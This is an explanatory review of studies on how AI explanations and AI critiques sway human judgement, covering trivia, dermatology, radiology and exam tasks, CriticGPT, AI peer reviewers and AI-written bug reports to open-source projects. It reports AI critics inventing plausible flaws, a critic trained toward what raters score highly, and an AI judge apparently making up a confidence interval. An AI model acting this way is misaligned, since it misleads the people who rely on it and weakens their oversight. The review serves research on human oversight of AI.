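*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered test with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight questions about obscure facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared using real AI systems. Half of the answers were wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Half of the answers came with an explanation, and half came with links to three web pages. The table shows how often people accepted the answers.

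| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones in the first column because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of right and wrong answers by amounts that did not differ significantly. Sources increased acceptance of right answers but reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Signal detection measures calculated from these averages show that an explanation alone moves the threshold c from −0.61 to −0.86 and d′ from −0.33 to −0.17. Sources alone barely change c, to −0.55, but raise d′ to 0.15. Most of the reduction in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared when an explanation accompanied the sources.

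Explanations also made people less inclined to look further. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask. When the answer included an explanation, only 28% did, and participants were more confident in their final answers.

Kim and colleagues found that every linked page was real and relevant and that most of the information was accurate, which is partly why the sources helped. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

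Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, and a rough division shows that the share is roughly half. People still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident, and the three questions they appeared in may have differed from the others in other ways.

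### Laypeople and physicians judging skin conditions

The largest recent experiment on expertise concerns skin disease. Xu, Hu and colleagues released it as a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published it under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here come from the preprint.

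The researchers asked 623 laypeople to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation written by a language model. The AI was right about ten of each person's photographs and wrong about two.

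AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Written explanations had the largest effects, raising accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. The effects of heat maps and similar images fell in between.

Written explanations helped laypeople overall because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with seeing the bare prediction, laypeople who saw an explanation did 4.8 points better when the AI was right and 6.5 points worse when it was wrong. These effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 58% of the time. Below that level, laypeople would do better without the explanation, unless they noticed the errors and became more cautious. An AI critic could be right less often than that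 where real flaws are rare.

Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations helped laypeople more than heat maps or similar images did, and the advantage was clearest for explanations the dermatologists considered poor. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. People may have responded more to being given reasons than to the content of those reasons.

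The explanations of wrong diagnoses rarely contained fabrications and more often applied a genuine medical criterion to a feature that was ambiguous in the photograph. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Doctors do treat asymmetry as a warning sign, but a layperson who looked back at the photograph could see it without knowing how much asymmetry a harmless mole can have.

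In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs, with no list of answers to choose from. The AI's help raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points, and its mistakes had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas for less experienced people "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

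The physicians' resistance to bad advice is less certain than it sounds, because without the AI they had put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. Bad advice could hardly lower that score, so a stable score does not show that they recognised the advice as bad. Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more. But the researchers classed people as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. That would include people who ignored the AI but didn't know the diseases, and students presumably knew fewer of the diseases than physicians did.

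It is also not clear that physicians are better off without explanations. Their accuracy improved most with the prediction alone and least with written explanations, but the gap of about eight points was not statistically significant. Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Some made their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's and could revise. Others saw the AI's diagnosis alongside the photograph from the start, then reconsidered with the diagnosis hidden. Committing to an answer first should make people less likely to adopt the AI's diagnosis of an ambiguous image.

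Average final accuracy was about the same whether or not the AI came first, for both laypeople and physicians. Deference seemed to increase when the AI came first. Among laypeople, the share who answered none of the cases correctly when the AI was wrong rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, in the group that read written explanations. Each of the eight groups had about 19 physicians, so this increase represents three or four people.

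The order effect is therefore plausible but not well established. Delaying advice may also have a drawback, because early advice can improve a person's first guess or make it worse. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors more when they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

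### One-sided, two-sided and persuasive explanations

If explanations that argue only for an AI's answer make people too accepting, adding arguments against it might make them more careful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

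There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long working text that some models generate before answering. The third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial systems display. The last two groups read explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. One group read explanations for the answer only, and the other read explanations both for and against it. The final two columns are calculated from the group averages.

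| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the paired arguments genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a narrower claim. People told them apart about as well with the reasoning traces, and 60.4% of judgments were correct in both groups. Traces and one-sided arguments made people more willing to say that an answer was right than they were with no explanation, while the paired arguments did not. The paired arguments would therefore have an advantage wherever accepting a wrong answer does more harm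 than rejecting a right one.

The results are also more favorable to explanations in general than the paper's title suggests. Every kind of explanation led people to accept more right answers, and only the one-sided argument led them to accept more wrong ones, by about four points. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation. All of these differences are tentative, because each percentage is based on about 100 judgments and a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

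People's sense of being helped did not reliably show whether they had judged an answer correctly. They called the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly, whereas when they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. With the arguments written afterwards, people judged better when they felt helped. They were correct 60% of the time instead of 50% with the one-sided arguments, and 64% instead of 51% with the paired ones.

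*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how forceful writing in AI explanations affects people's decisions. In the study, 320 people read a few facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also read an explanation of it, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

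None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive style had a slightly weaker effect, and the extremely persuasive style, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had the weakest. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

An explanation therefore doesn't need to be forceful to increase reliance, and one that is too forceful may put people off. The task also left little room for an explanation to help, because participants could already see the facts it used, and a student's study hours and absences couldn't settle whether that student had passed.

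### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Spitzer and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence for explanations in medicine. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others had help from the language model GPT-4, which gave them either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

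Radiologists given step-by-step AI explanations were right more often than those given no AI help (by 12.2 percentage points), a single diagnosis (7.2 points) or a ranked list of diagnoses (9.7 points). Those given the single diagnosis or the list did not do significantly better than those without AI.

Some of this advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65%. Step-by-step explanations still did better than the other formats after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. They had no significant effect in the cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, but that comparison left out the cases where format could have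 mattered most.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the steps helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors, but the rates at which radiologists adopted its wrong diagnoses only partly support this. They adopted them about 30% of the time with step-by-step explanations and between 25% and 31% of the time with the single diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. The steps therefore did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors than the single diagnosis did. With the ranked list, however, they adopted the wrong first diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time.

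A list of alternatives made people less critical, while arguments for and against an answer appeared to make students more critical. This may be because of what the arguments were about. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind it and more masses in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. GPT-4's list put "metastatic carcinoma" first as the best fit, gave reasons why each of the other four diagnoses was less likely, and did not mention melanoma. All the objections were to the other four, which made the first diagnosis look stronger. Spitzer and colleagues add that a list of five can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.

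Length cannot explain the difference, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189.

### When explanations help

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare two tasks more directly in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*: LSAT logic questions and visual puzzles in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. The AI was right 60% of the time on both.

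On the logic questions, people who read a written explanation from ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answer. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 47.5% and 27.5%. Only the group with written explanations did better than the AI alone. On the visual puzzles, people did no better with written explanations than with the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, those who read an explanation found the correct answer only 16% of the time, the lowest of any format, although the differences between formats narrowly missed statistical significance. In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 people became more confident but no more accurate after reading or seeing an explanation.

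The next table compares how the percentage of correct decisions changed in several of these experiments when people had a written explanation as well as the AI's answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts, no sources (Kim and colleagues) | +11.0 | −4.6 |
| Moles, laypeople (Xu and colleagues) | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Exam problems, argument for (Palod and colleagues) | +13.6 | −3.8 |
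| Exam problems, arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | +7.3 | +7.3 |
| Logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | +26.7 | +20.0 |

Explanations helped people follow good advice in every row, but helped them resist bad advice only in the last two. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, and readers can compare a written explanation with it line by line. For the obscure facts, readers could not confirm the population figures from Theta's account of Brazil, but they could check whether the figures agreed with the conclusion. A layperson can see the photograph of a mole but doesn't know how much asymmetry is too much. Visual puzzles also contain all the necessary information, so that alone is not enough for an explanation to help people resist bad advice. Perhaps matching a verbal description to the shapes was too much work.

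This account fits the results, but these experiments weren't designed to test it. The logic result also needs repeating, because Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group and Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit with LSAT questions. The quality of the explanations may partly explain the difference between the two studies. When Cohen and colleagues reused the expert-written explanations from the earlier study, people who read them got 55.5% of the questions right, well below the figure for people who read ChatGPT-5's. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

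Experts can sometimes check an explanation when the material alone isn't enough to check it. A radiologist who reads that long-standing blindness in one eye suggests a tumour there can judge the inference as well as the fact. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Experts may also not need an explanation. In the exam experiment, participants who said they already knew the answer were correct 80% of the time with no explanation and 62% with the paired arguments, although few participants said this.

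Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who can't check an explanation can still learn over time that its source is unreliable. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Some advisers were always right and others always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

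Conversations persuaded people more than simply stating the answer did. True arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when participants had been confident of their own answer beforehand, so the least confident people were the least protected against false answers. Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. An engineer who accepts the false critique of the binary search program would see no such evidence.

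## AI critics that report flaws which are not there, from 2022

To reject a false critique, an evaluator has to be satisfied that the flaw is absent, which is often harder than spotting a wrong answer. Early research on AI critics focused more on the flaws they could help people find. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Saunders and colleagues also asked whether models recognise flaws they fail to point out. The problem of models reporting flaws that do not exist became hard to ignore when OpenAI applied critics to code.

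### Catching more bugs and inventing more

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review programs written by ChatGPT. To get code with known flaws, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

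A critic trained this way learns to produce what people rate highly, which could include invented bugs that sound real. The planted bugs limit this risk, because a programmer who knows where the bug is can tell whether a critique found it. They help less in judging the rest of the critique. Programmers agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about its other qualities, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to check obscure claims.

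CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than programmers who reviewed the code without help. The programmers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When the bugs were ones ChatGPT had introduced itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers thought the programmers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they didn't know some of the libraries and because some bugs were very hard to spot.

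CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than the programmers did, though less often than ChatGPT. In a review of a short Python program that encrypts text, CriticGPT objected that the program ignores the authentication tag, a code that lets the recipient detect tampering. It also objected that the program imports the library pycryptodome as `Crypto` instead of the "preferred" `Cryptodome`, risking a clash with an outdated and insecure library.

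McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments describes an invented bug, but they don't say which. The objection about the tag is sound, because the program never checks it. The objection about the name is more likely to be invented, since `Crypto` is the normal name for pycryptodome and `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate edition of the library. But the outdated library does exist, is insecure and uses the name `Crypto`. The background is accurate even if the bug is not there, as in the overflow critique of the binary search program.

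Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include a given bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + w × number of passages criticised

where w is a weight that they could adjust. A larger w favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more invented ones. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for people using the critiques, and testing each one properly would have cost too much.

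### What reviewers did with the invented bugs

In another condition, programmers received CriticGPT's critique as a draft and edited it. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own. These teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than programmers working without the critic.

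Most of that excess was presumably in CriticGPT's draft, and the programmer left it in when editing. If so, paid reviewers who could run the code accepted some false critiques. The experiment does not show how many, partly because a programmer might have left in a trivial complaint without thinking it mattered.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time.

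McAleese and colleagues take this as confirmation that CriticGPT found hundreds of real errors, and it probably did find many. But the only people who checked the errors had just read the critic's account of them, and anyone persuaded by a false critique would have added to the 24%. The two percentages also come from different sets of answers, because the critic chose the first set. Still, raters did not see a serious problem in the remaining 76%, so they were far from accepting everything the critic reported.

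One experiment checked people's decisions against the correct answers. Programmers saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with critiques of both. They had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing power for the task, because they had sampled many solutions to find each difficult pair but only one critique of each solution. Current models might do much better than this early critic. But a critic that is preferred to human reviewers and catches more planted bugs may still not help people decide which program works.

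### Criticisms of scientific papers

The most detailed evidence on how often AI critics are wrong comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that invented Theta). The researchers collected reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some were the journals' own human reviews, and others came from three AI models that could read the manuscript, its supplementary files and any code, run programs and search the web. The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating the ones in their own subfields.

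Each scientist first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance. If they rated it at least marginally significant, they then decided whether its evidence was sufficient. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| | Correct | Evidence sufficient, where rated | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 92.2% | 48.2% |
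| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models were correct significantly less often than the top-rated human. This comparison is demanding because the scientists picked the top reviewer after rating the criticisms, which favored reviewers who happened to make few mistakes. The models' correct criticisms were more significant on average than even the top-rated human's, and GPT-5.2 had the highest share of criticisms that were good in every respect. An author would have reason to want these reviews, even though roughly one criticism in six or seven was not rated correct.

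The scientists had instructions to mark a criticism as incorrect if they had "any slight doubt" about it or if it was not clearly stated, so the rate of invented flaws must be lower than 14 to 18%, but by an unknown amount. The models wrote their reviews in December 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models.

Even specialists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms, human and AI, and agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. They mostly agreed on criticisms that both accepted. The published counts imply that at least one scientist rejected each of 165 criticisms, but both rejected only 36 of them. A strict rule about doubt would produce some of these disagreements. But if two experts in the subfield usually disagree about a criticism that either of them rejects, a less expert evaluator is unlikely to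 identify false ones reliably.

### Why the criticisms were wrong

The scientists also left written comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviews. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI did not know what was normal in the field. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing, but explained that the CERN research centre keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

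Critiques of this kind are partly true, since an evaluator who looks for the missing details will not find them. The mistake is treating the omission as a flaw, and only someone familiar with the field's customs is likely to notice that mistake.

Another 37 comments concerned criticisms that something was missing from a paper when it was there. For example, climate models underestimate fine-particle pollution in heavily polluted regions, and Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting this known bias. The paper did describe a correction, with an equation that adjusts the models' output to match observed pollution, but the review quoted a sentence from elsewhere in the paper that did not mention it.

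Kim and colleagues attribute these mistakes to how the AI agents handled long material. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary, which could lose details. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done by giving the same models shorter papers. An evaluator can check such a criticism by searching the paper, although a search for the critic's wording may fail if the paper describes the correction in other terms.

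About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and these were almost as likely to be correct as the others (81.8% compared with 84.4%). The models also made the same criticisms as one another far more often than people did. The same criticism appeared in about 21% of the pairs drawn from two AI reviews of a paper, compared with about 3% of the pairs drawn from two human reviews.

The trade-off between finding flaws and inventing them may be easing, if an AI judge's ratings can be trusted. Kim and colleagues also had an AI judge score newer models on 78 of the papers. It rated 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, but they covered only 27% of the good points that human reviewers had made. When the researchers raised the limit from five criticisms per paper to 15, GPT-5.4 made about twice as many and covered 42% of the human points, while the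 share rated good rose slightly to 95%.

### Evidence that nobody rated

Scientists rated the evidence only for criticisms they had already accepted as correct. The high evidence scores in the table therefore do not show that an evaluator could use evidence to tell true criticisms from false ones.

An evaluator who does not yet know whether a criticism is correct would need both figures. Suppose that 86.2% of a critic's claims are correct, like GPT-5.2's, and that the evidence looks sufficient for 97.1% of the correct ones. If q is the share of incorrect claims whose evidence also looks sufficient, then the chance that a claim with sufficient-looking evidence is correct is

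0.862 × 0.971 / (0.862 × 0.971 + 0.138 × q)

If q is 10%, the chance is 98%, and good evidence is a very useful sign. If q is 50%, the chance is 92%. If q is 97.1%, the chance is still 86.2%, so the evidence doesn't help the evaluator at all. The study is compatible with any of these values.

There is some reason to think q is high. The researchers instructed the AI reviewers to support every criticism with quotations and comments, so the false criticisms had them too. The criticism of the air pollution study quoted a real sentence from the paper and referred to a real weakness of climate models, but it left out the passage that answered it.

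The AI judges' verdicts are indirect evidence of how convincing the false criticisms were. Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts of one judge, GPT-5.4, with the scientists' verdicts on the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated. The judge accepted 702 of the 743 criticisms that both scientists had accepted (a hit rate of 94%) and 13 of the 36 that both had rejected (a false-alarm rate of 36%). These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9 and a bias (c) of about −0.6, so the judge could tell the two kinds apart fairly well but leaned towards accepting.

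AI reviewers wrote ten of the 13 false criticisms that the judge accepted. Kim and colleagues concluded from reading them that precise technical language had persuaded the judge. In one, the reviewer asserted that a paper's method was "mathematically impossible" because of "the identifiability problem inherent in compositional data". Compositional data record only proportions, such as each microbe's share of a sample, so absolute amounts are difficult to recover from them. But the paper included a correction for this, which the judge did not take into account. The judge also accepted a criticism about bias in climate models and apparently made up a confidence interval to support it, with a lower bound above its upper bound.

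This resembles the effect of jargon on lay readers, but the evidence is thin. It comes from 13 cases that the researchers interpreted afterwards. They did not run an experiment comparing the same criticism in plain and technical language. Ten out of 13 would be unsurprising if AI reviewers had written most of the 36 criticisms that both scientists rejected. And the judge was a language model, which may not respond to technical language as people do.

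In a larger comparison, AI reviews were often clearer than human ones without being more correct. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 AI models with human reviewers on papers from two machine learning conferences. Fourteen of the models scored higher than the human reviewers for clarity, but only five scored higher for correctness. The clearest model, CycleReviewer-70B, scored 0.48 points above the human reviewers on a five-point scale for clarity, but 0.15 points below them for correctness.

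The strongest commercial models did better than people on both measures, so clear writing and accuracy can go together. The scores are indirect, though, because another language model assigned them and "correctness" meant agreement with human comments, after Deng and colleagues had removed those that other reviewers or the authors appeared to have refuted. Comments on a paper's figures are more direct evidence of invention, because the researchers had supplied only the text. Every model occasionally made such comments, but fewer than one in 20 papers.

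### Reports to software projects

Outside experiments, false critiques reach the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, who have to read whatever the public sends them. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, paid people who reported genuine security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained repeatedly about AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and the project stopped the payments at the end of January 2026. By October 2026, Stenberg was saying that the reports had improved. This could be because the models got better, or because people no longer had a financial incentive to send in anything that might pass.

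Better reports can take longer to judge. Bennée (2026) writes in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, began receiving more bug reports around March 2026. One account filed 120 "seemingly valid" issues within a few minutes. Over time, the maintainers found worthless reports harder to recognise, and they debated how much effort to spend on them because they feared missing genuine flaws.

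Bennée gives the example of an almost 4,000-word report about migration, the process by which QEMU moves a running virtual machine from one host to another. The report included software written to trigger the problem by altering the data in transit. After reading for a while, Bennée worked out that the receiving program shuts down if it receives junk. Bennée found the text persuasive but could not tell whether the issue was critical, and expected that a migration specialist would have to decide.

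Unlike the invented overflow in the binary search program, the shutdown may well happen exactly as the report describes. The dispute is over whether it is a serious flaw, and a test that triggers the shutdown does not settle that. Shutting down might even be reasonable, depending on who can alter the data and what the program should do with junk. As with the particle physics paper, an evaluator could verify the facts in the critique and still accept a flaw that the experts would not recognise as one.

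A specialist may not be available. About a third of QEMU's code has no maintainer who can actively look after it, and nearly half of the open confidential reports concern neglected areas like these. Bennée expects probably nobody will look at them again. Long reports also wear people out. QEMU has experimented with language models for sorting reports, but a person still has to decide what to do about each one.

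Bennée does not say how many of the reports were wrong. The account does suggest that even if a smaller share of reports were worthless, the remaining worthless ones would not necessarily be easier to judge. Maintainers could once reject many worthless reports at a glance, but the ones that now get through look more like good reports, with version numbers, commands and an analysis of the cause.

### Written reasons for rejecting an idea

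None of this evidence separates the effect of a critic's written explanation from the effect of its verdict. An experiment on proposals for new health projects comes closer, because some people saw only an AI's verdict and others also saw its reasons. When the AI recommended rejecting a proposal, its reasons were in effect a critique.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on global health equity, run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social enterprises. The evaluators decided whether each entry was good enough to go on to the next round. They made some decisions without AI help, some with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and some with both the recommendation and a written rationale. GPT-4 wrote the rationale as a plausible case for its verdict, so the rationale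 may not describe how it reached that verdict.

In this early version of the study, evaluators with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the AI failed an entry on an objective criterion, one that evaluators could settle from the facts, including a rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, which called for personal judgement, evaluators followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Rationales seem to have had more influence when evaluators had little to check them against.

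The effects were similar for experts and non-experts, but this is weak evidence that expertise offers no protection. Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. These people may know the competition well without knowing much about the medicine or technology in a particular proposal.

Evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective reason to fail an entry were more likely to overrule the AI, particularly when they had a rationale to read. Closer scrutiny may have helped them find mistakes, or they may have already disagreed with the AI and clicked around looking for grounds to overrule it.

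A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,002 decisions. People with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. Rationales that were more persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria drove this agreement. Lane and colleagues suggest that evaluators used a coherent story as a shortcut to a decision.

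The versions differ on whether people made better decisions with the AI's recommendations and rationales than with no AI help. In the 2025 version, recommendations improved decisions with or without a rationale, and adding a rationale brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes what appears to be a newer version, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with a rationale did not. The rationales made people particularly likely to follow the AI when it wrongly recommended rejection, and less likely to check a recommendation for themselves and correctly overrule it.

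Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the newer version, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI's recommendations about 75% of the time in both groups that saw them, compared with 54% for people who had not seen them. If those figures are right, the rationales had little effect on how often people followed the AI and mainly changed which recommendations they followed.

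According to Okoone, the rationales led people to advance fewer weak proposals but to reject more of the promising ones. If we count the AI's claim that a proposal should not advance as a critique, people accepted more true critiques and more false ones, which is what a lower threshold for accepting critiques would produce. The 2025 version also reports signs that rationales increased the rejection of unconventional proposals with high potential.

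A rejection counted as wrong if it disagreed with a panel of four experts. Whether a project deserves to advance is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these rejections may have been defensible. Whether a program has a bug is usually less a matter of opinion, and the early version found that rationales had no significant effect on objective criteria. The experiment therefore applies most directly to critiques that depend on judgement, such as whether an omission matters or how serious a crash is.

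## How a false critique comes to feel confirmed

Suppose an engineer is reviewing the Python binary search program with the longer critique beside it. The engineer learned to program in Java, has written Python for a few years, and has twenty more comments to review before lunch. The program does not have the overflow bug, and running one line of Python would show this. The experiments on fluency, jargon and AI advice suggest how the engineer might come to believe in the bug anyway. No experiment followed a person through the whole process, so the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

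### From first reading to acceptance

The critique is easy to read because its sentences are short, its ideas come in order, and the engineer uses words like "array" and "index" every day. The experiments linking ease to belief mostly used isolated trivia statements, so it is an inference that ease also makes a code critique more believable. Because the effect of colour contrast was small or absent, the gain in believability is probably modest.

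The engineer may then wonder how adding two positive numbers could give a negative one, and the word "overflow" seems to explain it. Cruz and Lombrozo found that a technical term can hide a gap in a nearly circular explanation, although they measured satisfaction, not belief. The one-line critique resembles such an explanation. The longer critique leaves less of a gap because it describes the mechanism, so the term probably matters more in the short version.

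The chain of causes also seems complete. An engineer who checks each link, from the oversized sum to the negative index, will find that it follows from the one before. The mistake is the critic's unstated premise that this program stores the sum in 32 bits. A reader used to Java can supply that premise without noticing.

Experiments support part of this step. Written explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers about obscure facts and wrong diagnoses of moles, but the experiments do not show that a feeling of completeness was the reason. Research on hindsight offers one possible account. According to the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), people can mistake the ease of understanding an outcome for a sign that it was likely all along, and they tend to settle on one causal story and neglect other reasonable ones. But that research concerns events that people believe have happened,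 whereas the engineer is still deciding whether the bug exists.

Then the engineer recognises the bug in Java's standard library, which a student who had never heard of it could not do. Recognising the bug is weak evidence for the critique, because the same formula did fail in a respected library. The studies of seductive details measured learning, so it is an inference that the story makes a false critique more believable. The story could even mislead a careful engineer, who might look up the history, find it accurate, and feel that the critique has passed a check.

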